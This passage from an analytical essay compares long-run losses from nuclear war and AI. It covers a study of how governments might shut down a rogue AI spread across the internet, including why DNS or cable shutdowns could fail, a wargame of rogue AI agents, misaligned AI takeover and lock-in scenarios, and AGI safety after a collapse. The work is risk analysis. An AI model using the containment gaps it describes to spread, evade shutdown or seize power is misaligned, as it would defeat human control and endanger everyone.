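Vermeer next considers shutting down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. One way would be to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. That system depends on 13 "root servers" run by 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States. Without these servers, most name searches would fail after about a day, once stored records had expired. However, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

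Another way to shut down the internet would be to get the largest network companies to withdraw the routes along which data travels. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks. Governments could also cut physical connections, but there are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private networks would still work. Even a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organize that work without the internet.

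The last response is to use other AI. One program might copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another might search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more promising than the other options, but nobody has shown that they would work. A search program under tight human control may be too limited to succeed, but giving it as much freedom as its target could turn it into a second rogue AI. Its owners could give it an advantage by running it on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

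Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. He calls the study preliminary, and its scope may make the outlook seem worse than it is. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or bargain with the AI. He also assumed that countries had no time to coordinate, though he thinks planning ahead could give them better options. The study is good evidence that the United States has no simple way to switch off an AI that has spread around the world, but weaker evidence about how well many prepared governments could do if they acted early.

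People might also lose time arguing about what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread as far as the one in the scenario. The designers chose how far it had spread, so the exercise does not show that a real AI could get that far unnoticed. It does suggest how a takeover attempt might lead to war between states if a government blamed the wrong attacker.

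### Would people survive under AI rule?

An AI ruler could keep power without killing everyone. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution with overwhelming military strength could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, but they think this is far more than stability requires. If people could not build dangerous weapons or a rival power, the ruler could leave them alone in most other ways.

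This removes one reason for an AI to kill people, but it does not give the AI a reason to keep them alive. A system that did not care about people might still take their farmland for power stations, or heat the planet with its factories. Keeping 8 billion people alive might take only a tiny share of a very rich AI civilization's resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare could be enough to save them. Nobody knows whether a misaligned system would have that concern.

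Published forecasts don't settle whether a misaligned AI takeover would be irreversible. On Metaculus, forecasters at one point gave a 19% chance of an "AI dystopia" by 2050 and a 3.7% chance of a "paperclipalypse", a scenario named after an imaginary AI that turns the world into paper clips. Comparing these figures doesn't give the odds of surviving a takeover, because the dystopia is mainly a world in which some people use AI to oppress others, and it need not involve a takeover by AI. An estimate of those odds would have to assume that misaligned systems had already taken control.

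Survival would matter enormously to the people concerned, but it would have less effect on the long-run loss. Suppose f is 1 for extinction and 0.75 for a comfortable life without power. If people had a 50% chance of surviving in comfort and otherwise went extinct, the average f would be 0.875. The expected long-run loss would be only one eighth lower than if extinction were certain, even though 4 billion more people would be expected to live.

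Survivors would also have some chance of regaining control. That chance could be significant if the AI's hold on power was weak, but if the AI was secure enough to let people live freely, they would probably have little chance of removing it.

### Could an AI-run future be good?

Someone could accept that a takeover would be permanent and still doubt that it would be a great loss. The writer who put the yearly extinction risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion takes this view. He believes that total happiness is what ultimately matters, and he would be surprised if humans were the most efficient way to produce it. If AI systems can be happy and can live in far greater numbers than people, an AI-run future might contain more happiness than a human one. On this view, f could be close to zero or even negative.

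Relying on this is risky because we do not know whether AI systems can feel anything. If they cannot, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness, and if they can, a misaligned ruler might treat them badly. Finnveden and colleagues warn that frequent resetting and testing, which are among the main ways to keep an institution stable, would raise severe ethical problems if the AI systems could be harmed. In that case, a takeover could make the future worse than an empty one, with f above 1.

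A misaligned AI might never come to pursue what is good, even if, as a defender of AI rule might argue, intelligent beings tend to discover what is good when they think for long enough. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions with very different starting goals might eventually reach similar conclusions if they were willing to keep doing philosophy. But a system that wants to preserve its present goals has a reason to avoid that kind of thinking, and even a system that worked out what was good might not care about it.

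People who share Parfit's concern with the sciences, the arts and a just world might disagree about whether a world ruled by AI could have all three. AI systems could surely make scientific discoveries, and perhaps great art. It is less clear that a world could be just if its rulers had taken it by force from 8 billion people.

Ord's figures imply that a full-scale nuclear war, if one happened, would have about a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe. If a takeover that happened had an 80% chance of being permanent, the expected losses would be equal only if the AI-run future were worth 97.5% as much as the one people would otherwise have had, because an 80% chance of losing 2.5% of that value is equivalent to a 2% chance of losing all of it. Someone who thinks only that AI systems might create some value should therefore still regard a takeover as much the greater loss. Even the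 writer who doubts that humans are the best source of happiness thinks that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is a good rule of thumb.

### Could another intelligent species evolve?

The same writer gives another reason to treat AI differently from other causes of extinction. If an asteroid killed everyone, a new species as capable as ours might eventually evolve, but if AI did, he argues, it would still control the Earth, and any new species would evolve under its rule.

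He puts a number on the first possibility by considering an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. It took that long for humans to appear, so he assumes that a new intelligent species would take 66 million years on average if nothing interrupted its evolution. He doubles this to 132 million years to allow for further disasters, and assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then

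e^(−1,000 ÷ 132) = 0.05%

where both numbers are in millions of years.

The doubling does not quite fit the formula, which assumes that an intelligent species is equally likely to appear in any million-year period, whatever happened before. If that were true, a new disaster would not set evolution back. A more realistic assumption is that evolution needs a long period without a disaster. If it needed exactly 66 million years without one, and disasters came at random once every 66 million years on average, the average wait would be about 113 million years. His figure of 132 million is therefore reasonable if the original 66 million is right.

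That is the weak point. The figure comes from a single case, and we could not have observed a planet on which intelligence never evolved. Animals have lived on Earth for well over 500 million years, and as far as we know only one species has ever built an industrial civilization. The answer changes completely if the usual wait is longer:

| Average wait for a new intelligent species | Chance that none appears within a billion years |
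|---|---|
| 132 million years | 0.05% |
| 500 million years | 14% |
| 1 billion years | 37% |
| 5 billion years | 82% |

Evolution might have a better start after a nuclear war than it had after the asteroid, because monkeys or apes could survive in the tropics. But a new intelligent species descended from them would need to value roughly what we value, or its civilization might be no substitute for ours. The writer assumes that its values would be similarly good. Anyone who assumes this about an unknown descendant of monkeys needs a reason not to assume it about AI, which would at least have learned from human writing. One possible reason is that other mammals almost certainly feel pain and pleasure, and many care for their young, whereas we have no comparable evidence about AI.

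Re-evolution makes little difference to the overall danger from nuclear war because it matters only if everyone dies, which is already very unlikely. It doesn't reduce the risk that some people survive but never rebuild.

The contrast with AI holds only if the AI can maintain itself. If it killed everyone but could not repair its power stations or make new chips, it would stop working within years or decades, and evolution could then continue much as it would after an asteroid impact. An AI that planned ahead would presumably wait until it could survive without people, but one that malfunctioned or misjudged its abilities might not.

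## Could a nuclear war let one power lock in its values?

The technology that might keep AI systems in power for millions of years could do the same for a human government. A nuclear war could therefore do permanent damage even if most people survived and industry never stopped, because it might leave one regime free to decide everyone else's future. The argument has four steps:

1. A nuclear war ruins some of the great powers and the industries that supplied them with advanced chips.
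2. A power that escaped most of the damage no longer has a rival that can stop it.
3. That power builds AGI before anyone else can.
4. Its rulers use AGI to make their rule, and their values, permanent.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, gives an example in which a war with Russia largely destroys the economies of NATO, the American-led alliance, along with their chip supply. Russia is devastated too, so China dominates the world just as AGI is about to arrive. Shulman thinks this would make permanent totalitarianism much more likely, with one dictator's values overriding everyone else's. He considers this effect very large compared with the chance that the war kills everyone directly. In a 2020 comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, he wrote that he had long thought that chance very low for today's arsenals.

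Shulman also points out that his argument does not need a severe nuclear winter. A severe one would weaken it, because northern China is among the farming regions that would suffer most, and a starving China would struggle to dominate other countries. Someone who trusts the Los Alamos results should therefore expect less famine and fewer collapsed countries, but also a better chance that one great power comes through in good shape. A milder winter thus reduces one part of the war's chance of permanence, u, and may increase another.

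### Would any power be left to win?

Both sides in a full nuclear exchange would probably lose. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that deterrence works because a country that attacks another nuclear power can expect a second strike to destroy it. Jones (2026) describes Proud Prophet, an American wargame from 1983 in which players followed the doctrine of the time and the simulated war killed 500 million people.

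A country could win a smaller war. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* (Scouras, 2019) notes that the only nuclear war so far helped to end the fighting in the Pacific. The United States came out of it as the strongest country in the world, and was the only one with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It didn't use them to take over the world. Victory and a monopoly on the most powerful weapon were not enough to lock in its values, though the monopoly might have lasted much longer if it had also given the United States a way to stop everyone else's research.

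In Shulman's version, the winner avoids the problem of second strikes by staying out of the war. This is physically possible. By one estimate, no country could destroy more than about 65,000 square kilometres in a first strike, an area equal to about 3.4% of the world's urban land. A war between NATO and Russia could leave nearly every Chinese city standing.

The countries at war might not let another power take the lead. The writer who put the yearly extinction risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion argues that the United States might attack China to keep it from becoming the world's leading power. The first American plan for all-out nuclear war, in the early 1960s, already included strikes on China even if only the Soviet Union had gone to war. China might also join the war on Russia's side.

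The outcome depends a lot on who fights whom:

| War | Who might be left | Main obstacle to lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| NATO against Russia | China | One side might attack China too |
| United States against China | Russia, India or Europe | They would start further behind in AI |
| All three great powers | Smaller and more distant countries | They would need to build a chip industry |
| A limited war in which one side gives in | The winner | The loser still has people, factories and perhaps warheads |

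*AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a country losing the race to AGI might start a nuclear war. In that case, the countries fighting will probably be the two closest to AGI, and any power they spare will be well behind them. Shulman's example works only if the war starts for some other reason and happens to spare one of the leaders in AI.

### How long would it have no rival?

Even if China were largely undamaged, India, Brazil, Japan and others would remain. China might dominate trade but be unable to conquer them, because a nuclear deterrent is fairly cheap. Shulman cites a cost of $50 million to $100 million per long-range missile and warhead, based on American spending, so 200 would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. A new nuclear power would also have to pay for design and testing, but India and Pakistan already have warheads.

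The surviving power would therefore probably need AGI to get rid of its remaining rivals, and it would probably need many advanced chips to build AGI. Taiwan makes a large share of these chips. The Baker Institute (2024) expects that if China forced Taiwan to unify with it, industry around the world would be disrupted for years. In some of the institute's scenarios, China gains a working Taiwanese chip industry. If there is fighting, or if the United States and its allies impose an embargo, the shortages would probably be much worse than at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the economic loss could be as large as that of the Second World War.

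A ruined United States could not fight for Taiwan or organize an embargo, so China might capture Taiwan's chip factories intact but still struggle to run them. The factories need machines, chemicals and spare parts from many countries, and the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, a NATO member. A war that destroyed NATO's economies would cut off suppliers that China needs, even if China won.

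A shortage of chips might only delay lock-in. If the surviving power took 20 years to rebuild its chip industry and everyone else took 40, it would still reach AGI first. It could also use the chips already in its data centres, which might be enough if AGI was close when the war began.

But a delay would also give the regime more time to lose power. Until it had AGI, it would depend on officials and soldiers, and its leaders would grow old. Suppose it had a 3% chance each year of losing its dominant position, through a coup, a reform movement or the rise of another country. Its chance of keeping that position would be 74% over ten years, but only 22% over 50. The argument is therefore most convincing for a war fought shortly before AGI.

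AGI might also escape the regime's control. That would be a misaligned AI takeover, and the regime would be one of its victims.

### Is this outcome too unlikely to matter?

The writer who made the 6-in-a-trillion estimate replied to Shulman that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to AI-enabled lock-in this century was below 1 in 100 million. He added that *AGI and Lock-in* mostly makes claims about what is feasible, and that very little research has examined how likely lock-in is or how much it would matter whether a democracy or an autocracy built AGI first. Shulman agreed that researchers had published little in journals about AI developed by dictatorships. But he said that his own views went beyond what the paper covered, and that he did not consider lock-in a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led the way to AGI.

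Neither of them offered a detailed calculation, but we can check what the lower figure implies. Suppose the chance this century of a war that could start the four steps is only 1%, well below Ord's 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. For the overall chance of lock-in to be 1 in 100 million, the chance of lock-in after such a war would have to be 1 in a million. The four steps would then have an average chance of about 3%, because 0.03 to the fourth power is roughly 1 in a million. Chances that low are hard to defend for all four steps at once. They would mean, for example, that a war between great powers almost never spares another great power.

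With less extreme numbers the result is very different. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the war spares a great power, a 50% chance that nobody can challenge it before it has AGI, a 50% chance that it builds AGI and keeps control of it, and a 40% chance that its rulers then make their rule permanent. Each figure is invented and assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of lock-in is

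0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%

This is twice the 2% chance of permanence that Ord's figures imply for extinction and failed recovery together.

However, the war would not account for all of that 4%. Shulman's critic guesses that most of the risk of permanent global totalitarianism involves no major catastrophe, since a government could get far ahead in AI during peacetime. If the chance of lock-in without a war was already 3%, the war would add only one percentage point. Shulman's argument therefore requires lock-in to be clearly more likely after a war than in peacetime.

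A war might even lower the risk of lock-in, by destroying the government most likely to seize permanent power or by delaying AGI until the world was better prepared for it. Shulman's example is worrying because the war removes the democracies and leaves an autocracy. If the war instead ruined Russia and China and left the United States mostly intact, the danger would depend on whether American leaders wanted to keep such power and whether anyone at home could stop them.

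The critic also says that people debating catastrophic risk tend to argue first from dangers they understand fairly well, such as famine. When research suggests those dangers are small, they turn to dangers that nobody understands, such as the effect of a war on later values. The warning is fair, but Nick Beckstead raised the concern about lock-in in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), nine years before the critic published his estimate, so it is not a recent retreat. MacAskill has also said that a war's effect on the values of the civilization that follows could plausibly matter more than the chance of extinction.

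### Would the survivors have worse values?

A war might also change values slowly, without any single victor. Beckstead thinks humanity is significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people or more, but he sees several ways recovery might fail. If the catastrophe hit open societies hardest, authoritarian regimes would become relatively stronger, and later technology might make one of them permanent. A culture hostile to tolerance and equality might also spread worldwide and stay, even if no dictator imposed it.

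Beckstead's main reason for worry is that nobody knows why the last few centuries brought so much progress. Among the historians he asked, David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, no country would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. Beckstead suspects that historians agree even less about what caused democracy and the abolition of slavery. He compares humanity to someone tending a sapling without knowing how saplings work, who can't be sure it will still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

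The historical evidence is mixed. A reader reminded Beckstead that the Black Death improved life for many surviving peasants in western Europe, where a shortage of workers raised wages and serfdom nearly disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, though, landlords later gained more control over the peasants. Beckstead replied that the plague came before rapid modern progress began, so it cannot show whether a disaster would interrupt that progress. The world wars happened during this period of progress, but each killed less than 5% of the world's people.

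In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) argues that Beckstead and MacAskill are too confident that things would get worse after a collapse. He quotes MacAskill's view that the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun, and that people after a catastrophe would be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. In OscarD's scenario, a war begins when a country falls behind in the race to superintelligence, a severe nuclear winter follows, and the world's population drops below 1 billion.

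In that scenario, he thinks democracies would survive unusually well. The United States and Europe would suffer terribly, but so would Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are mostly democratic. He based this list partly on answers from AI models, but it is consistent with climate studies showing that the Southern Hemisphere would stay warmer.

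This is compatible with Shulman's view because the two describe different wars. OscarD's democracies (Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and South Africa) have about 165 million people between them, or 2% of the world's population. They could lead the world if a severe nuclear winter caused every great power to collapse. A mild nuclear winter would make it more likely that a great power survived, as Shulman describes. The democracies would have much less influence if, for example, China still had most of its 1.4 billion people and its factories.

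OscarD also asks how often democracy has arisen independently. With the help of the AI model Claude, he compiled a list of 74 major civilizations and scored how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. He found about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala in Mexico. He checked only the borderline cases by hand and calls the evidence weak.

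If we take the count at face value anyway, each civilization has a 4 in 74 chance, or about 5%, of inventing democracy. Among 36 separate societies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (70/74)³⁶, or about 86%. That supports OscarD's conclusion that some democracy would probably appear if a few dozen societies survived. But whichever society industrialized first might control the future, and the chance that any particular one was democratic would still be only about 5%. For a democracy to have an even chance of industrializing first, each democratic society would have to be 17.5 times as likely to do so as each undemocratic one, because there would be 17.5 times as many undemocratic ones.

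OscarD does expect democracies to have an advantage. He cites *Why Nations Fail*, which argues that political institutions open to many people help economies grow in the long run. An advantage of 17.5 times would be enormous, but survivors would not have to invent democracy from nothing. If rebuilding took tens or hundreds of years, people in places such as Australia would probably remember democracy and want it back. The count is therefore most relevant to a collapse long enough for people to forget democracy.

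He is also unsure whether the survivors would be crueller. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting food, but he expects communities that cooperate to do better than lone looters over several years. He agrees with MacAskill that the later world would probably be less democratic than today's, but overall he expects its values to be about as good as ours.

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, gave two reasons why this might not be enough. The world might become more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime, which could then make itself permanent. And bad values that would otherwise be temporary might become permanent by shaping the values of AGI.

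Denkenberger's second point makes the dispute depend on timing. Suppose that fear and hatred take 50 years to fade after a war. If the surviving countries need 200 years to rebuild and develop AGI, their values will have time to recover first. If they need only ten years, the people who build AGI will have lived through the war, and many will have lost their families in it. A less destructive war could therefore be more dangerous in this respect, because the survivors would develop AGI sooner.

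Denkenberger also published two models in 2022 which, according to a comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* (Ladish, 2020), imply that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce the value of the long-term future by 24% in one model and 7% in the other. The commenter considers both figures too high. They are 12 and 3.5 times the 2% that Ord's figures imply, and the gap between the two models shows how uncertain such estimates are.

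### Would a human regime be better than a misaligned AI?

Permanent rule by a human regime might be a smaller loss than permanent rule by misaligned AI. A dictator would probably keep at least some people alive, and most people value friendship, beauty and knowledge to some extent. Even selfish rulers usually care about their families and want someone to admire them. A misaligned AI might not care about any of these things.

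In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill counts a misaligned AI takeover as a future of roughly zero value. But he also thinks that futures in which humanity survives and stays in control would be, on average, less than 10% as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve, because few possible futures are truly great and people are unlikely to reach one by chance.

This makes f, the share of the future's value that is lost, depend on how good the future would otherwise have been. Suppose we expect a free humanity to achieve 10% of the best feasible value. If a permanent dictatorship achieved 5%, it would lose half of what we expected, so f would be 0.5. If it achieved 1%, f would be 0.9. If it achieved nothing, f would be 1, the same as for MacAskill's misaligned AI.

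A dictatorship might turn out badly even under a ruler who was not especially cruel. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think a near-best future might be possible even if only some people held the right moral views, because they could bargain with everyone else. Shulman worries about a single dictator for a similar reason. In a very rich future, giving many different groups much of what they value most would take few of the available resources. Groups that share power can each insist on their part, but a dictator can refuse them all.

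A cruel regime could also be worse than an indifferent AI. People sometimes want their enemies to suffer, whereas an AI pursuing only some unrelated goal would cause suffering as a by-product, if at all. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If a regime used 90% of its resources to create happiness and 10% to create suffering, the total would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 with a weight of 4, but 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 with a weight of 10, which is worse than an empty universe. No known regime has spent a tenth of its resources on cruelty for its own sake, but none has had permanent power.

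The same standard should apply to human and AI rulers. In a comment on Beckstead's essay for GiveWell, Shulman argued that the great long-run loss from an AI catastrophe would come from an AI civilization that was much less valuable than the one we might have had, or that did not last, rather than from human extinction itself. A human dictatorship could fail in the same ways, so the survival of the human species does not by itself make f small.

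One clear advantage of human rulers is that we know some have changed their minds. A dictator with centuries to think might come to care about other people, or at least lose interest in ruling them. This would help only if the regime had not already built AI systems to enforce its original values against everyone, including its own leaders.

It seems reasonable to set f somewhat lower for a human regime than for a misaligned AI, though nobody has good evidence for a particular number. If f is 0.5, the invented 4% chance of lock-in after a war would add 2 percentage points to the war's u × f, doubling the figure Ord's estimates imply. If lock-in was already 3% likely without the war, the war would raise that chance by only 1 percentage point, adding half a percentage point to u × f.

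## Would a recovered civilization face the danger of advanced AI again?

If the survivors of a nuclear war regained today's technology, they would be roughly where we are now, with AGI still to come. They might build it safely or lose control of it, so recovering from the war would not be enough to secure a good future.

In 2025, MacAskill described a version of this problem that he called "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. In his version, humanity safely builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but a catastrophic setback then destroys the technology, and later generations have to go through the same dangerous transition again.

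### A setback after a safe passage

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first passage, and let q be the chance of a catastrophic setback afterwards if the first passage goes well. MacAskill's simplest model allows one setback and gives the second passage the same risk as the first. Humanity can fail the first time, with probability p. Or it can succeed the first time (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and then fail the second time (p). Adding these together gives

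chance of existential catastrophe = p + (1 − p)qp

If p and q are both 10%, the total is 10.9%, so the possibility of a setback adds 0.9 percentage points.

Setbacks might also happen repeatedly. Let E be the chance that humanity eventually fails, measured from the start of a passage. After a setback, humanity is back at the start, so its chance of eventual failure is E again:

E = p + (1 − p)qE

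Solving for E gives

E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)q)

With p at 10%, the two formulas give these results:

| Chance of a setback after a safe passage (q) | At most one setback | Any number of setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 52.6% |

Repeating the passage makes little difference unless setbacks are common. When p and q are both 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces E ten times as much as lowering q by one point, because p applies to every passage, while q only affects whether there are more passages.

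For nuclear war, MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a war after AGI causes a catastrophic setback, and a 10% risk of existential catastrophe in the second passage. Multiplying these gives an added risk of 0.5%, five times Ord's estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war. MacAskill takes Ord's figure to be mainly the risk of direct extinction, although half of it comes from failed recovery. But the 5% is only an illustration, and it looks high beside the 0.5% chance of collapse in Ord's figures. With a 0.5% chance of a setback, the added risk would be 0.05%, or half of Ord's estimate.

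A world with safe superintelligence might also prevent such wars. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* accepts that later catastrophes would hardly matter if AGI came soon and either killed everyone or solved all our other problems. MacAskill doubts that the outcome would be so clear-cut. Several rival states might each control a superintelligence, and their AI systems might make weapons cheaper and speed up crises.

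One reader replied that AI systems and robots could preserve a civilization's skills through a disaster, since they do not catch diseases or need farms. This argument is stronger for pandemics than for nuclear war, because warheads would also destroy data centres and power stations.

### Would one success predict another?

MacAskill's formula treats the risk in each passage as independent. Another reader suggested that the risk may be more like tossing a coin that has either two heads or two tails, where we don't know which coin we have but every toss gives the same result. If controlling superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy, a civilization that managed it once could probably manage it again.

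This can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each attempt, and a 10% chance that it is very hard, with a 91% risk. The risk at the first attempt is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

If the first attempt succeeds, the problem is almost certainly the easy kind, and the risk on the second attempt falls to about 1.9%. This is reassuring only if a later civilization could find the same solution and that solution keeps working as AI becomes more powerful.

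### A war before AGI

If a nuclear war happens before AGI, the survivors cannot take comfort from an earlier success, because nobody will have come through the arrival of AGI safely yet. MacAskill's formula does not fit this case either, because the war would replace the dangerous period ahead of us with a later one, rather than add a second period to one that humanity had already survived. *Update: an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* treats our own dangerous period separately from all later ones because their risks might differ.

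The following calculation is not MacAskill's, but it extends his reasoning to a war before AGI. Let d be the chance that the war is itself permanent, through extinction, failed recovery or lock-in. Let p₁ be the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI without the war, and p₂ the same risk after a recovery. Without the war, the total risk is p₁. With it, the total is d + (1 − d)p₂, because the survivors face AI only if the war has not already done permanent damage. The war therefore adds

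d + (1 − d)p₂ − p₁

The table uses p₁ = 10% and two values of d. The lower value, 2%, is what Ord's figures imply for extinction and failed recovery.

| AI risk after recovery (p₂) | Added risk if d = 10% | Added risk if d = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 points | −3.1 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 18 points | 11.6 points |

When p₂ equals p₁, the war adds slightly less than d, because AI would have ruined some of the futures that the war ruins. It is easy to forget to subtract p₁, which would make the war appear to add 19 percentage points instead of 9 when d, p₁ and p₂ are all 10%.

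The lower d is, the more the answer depends on whether the second attempt at AGI would be safer than the first. If d is 2% and p₂ is twice p₁, most of the long-run damage comes from the later risk from AI, even though the war rarely does permanent harm. The formula leaves out other dangers survivors might face before the second attempt, including another nuclear war, and it treats every existential catastrophe as an equal loss.

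### How much knowledge of AI safety would survive?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical research and 500 on other work. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people everywhere, about six of the technical researchers would survive, and finding food would take up their time. They would also be the only people with the field's practical knowledge, such as which training methods failed and how to interpret a system's odd behaviour.

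The field's computer files would not last long without care. Some solid-state drives may start to lose data after a few years without power. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* reports that magnetic tapes and hard drives degrade within decades. Even if a copy of a safe AI system survived, people would need working chips and the right software to run it.

Other materials last much longer. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* gives rough lifetimes of 50 years for CDs, at least 500 for paper in good conditions, and at least 1,000 for an archive in the Arctic. Microsoft's researchers have used lasers to write data inside glass. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* reports a capacity of 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick, and accelerated ageing tests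 suggest the data could last more than 10,000 years.

Reading the glass takes a special camera system and machine-learning software, so it would be useless for teaching survivors how to farm. This difficulty matters less for AI safety, because nobody needs to know how to control AGI until they have computers that could run it. A recovered civilization would still have to recognize the plate as a record and work out how to decode it.

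The archive might not need to be large. One reader of MacAskill's argument thought the most important ideas behind today's AI would fit into a small book. Copying files to new devices is very cheap, so a digital archive could survive indefinitely if people somewhere kept making computers. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes sending "alignment backup kits" to people around the world, with small grants for secure storage, and building havens where researchers could continue their work. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) uses the term "recovery kits" for similar collections of general knowledge. A commenter on *Announcing the EA Archive*, which describes an attempt to save material for survivors, warned that people faced with millions of books might not know where to start.

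Matt Putz, replying to MacAskill, expects people in a recovered civilization to try very hard to learn what we knew. Historians would be fascinated by a lost civilization more advanced than their own. The knowledge would also be worth a lot of money, because investors and scientists could learn which technologies had worked and which had not been worth pursuing. By the time people were close to building AGI again, they might be able to read records that earlier generations couldn't use.

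But they would be looking for ways to build powerful AI as well as to control it. Putz thinks economic growth might be faster the second time and that serious investment in AI might start earlier. Greater wealth might make countries less inclined to fight over AI, but faster progress would leave less time for safety research. Recovering the methods for building AI but not those for controlling it would be particularly dangerous.

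Methods for making AI capable may be hard to separate from methods for making it safe. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, both to make AI more capable and to make it behave as they intend. A civilization that rediscovered how to build advanced AI might therefore also rediscover some of today's safety methods. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody yet knows whether those methods would work on superintelligence.

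If a war happened in the next few years, even a perfect archive would contain unfinished research instead of a proven solution. Later researchers could use it to save time and learn which ideas had failed, but it could not bring p₂ close to zero.

### Would people be more careful the second time?

In MacAskill's version, later people would probably discover that an earlier civilization had built AGI. Putz thinks this discovery would radically change how governments approached AGI. If a war happened before AGI was built, later people would learn only that we had been trying to build it and that many of us were worried. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes keeping a record on the Moon that includes our conflicts and the dangers we neglected, so that a later civilization could avoid repeating our mistakes. Survivors would first need a way to retrieve it.

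Warnings also lose their effect over time. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) covers 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, mostly in and around the basin of the Vltava, a Czech river. Seven extreme floods struck in that time. For one generation after a flood, people built new settlements higher above the water, but the second generation built about as low as people had before the flood.

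The likely explanation is that people stopped being cautious once the last witnesses had died. But Fanta and colleagues note that people may have remembered the floods and decided that living near water was worth the risk. That would be no more encouraging for AI, because AGI could offer enormous benefits straight away, and a warning from centuries earlier might do little to deter people from building it.

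If survivors took 200 years to reach AGI again, eight generations would separate its builders from the war. Those builders would probably have better written records than medieval villagers had. But people would mainly learn from a nuclear war to fear nuclear weapons. They would have much less reason to fear AI unless it had clearly helped cause the war, for example through a race to build AGI.

After a shorter recovery, many witnesses would still be alive, but the hatred caused by the war would also remain. Governments that did not trust one another would find it harder to agree on limits on AI or let inspectors into their data centres. MacAskill also suggests that later governments might be worse than ours, resources might be scarcer, and survivors might inherit dangerous technologies without the safety culture that once surrounded them.

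He expects p₂ to be higher than p₁ because he thinks our society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If we are doing better than a typical civilization would, a second attempt will probably go worse. In his example of a setback after AGI, the first passage carries a 5% risk, a setback has a 10% chance of happening, and the second passage carries a 20% risk. The possibility of a setback then adds about 2 percentage points of AI risk, or 40% of the original risk. Someone who thinks our society is handling AI unusually badly could use the same reasoning to argue that p₂ will be lower.

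Without better evidence, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that p₂ equals p₁. Part of the difficulty of controlling superintelligence comes from the technology itself and would be the same for both civilizations. The case for a large improvement is weak, since it depends on people remembering the right lesson for long enough and acting on it.

### A safer second attempt would not excuse the war

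One commenter on *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* argued that a massive shock, such as a nuclear war, might be one of the few remaining ways for humanity to survive AGI. The commenter reasoned that a smaller population would have fewer AI projects and less pressure to race. A poorer one might have to stop building AI while continuing safety research, which costs much less. Another commenter asked why people shouldn't worry that the first would try to cause such a shock.

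If d is 2%, p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 5%, the formula implies that the war lowers the long-run risk by 3.1 percentage points, which can seem to support the first commenter. But the formula gives no weight to the billions of people who might burn or starve, and killing them would be an atrocity even if it improved the odds for later generations.

The supposed benefit is also very uncertain. With the same d and p₁, it disappears once p₂ is above about 8.2%, and nobody can estimate p₂ that precisely. Governments that want fewer AI projects and slower progress could agree to limit AI development without killing anyone.

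## How likely is each catastrophe?

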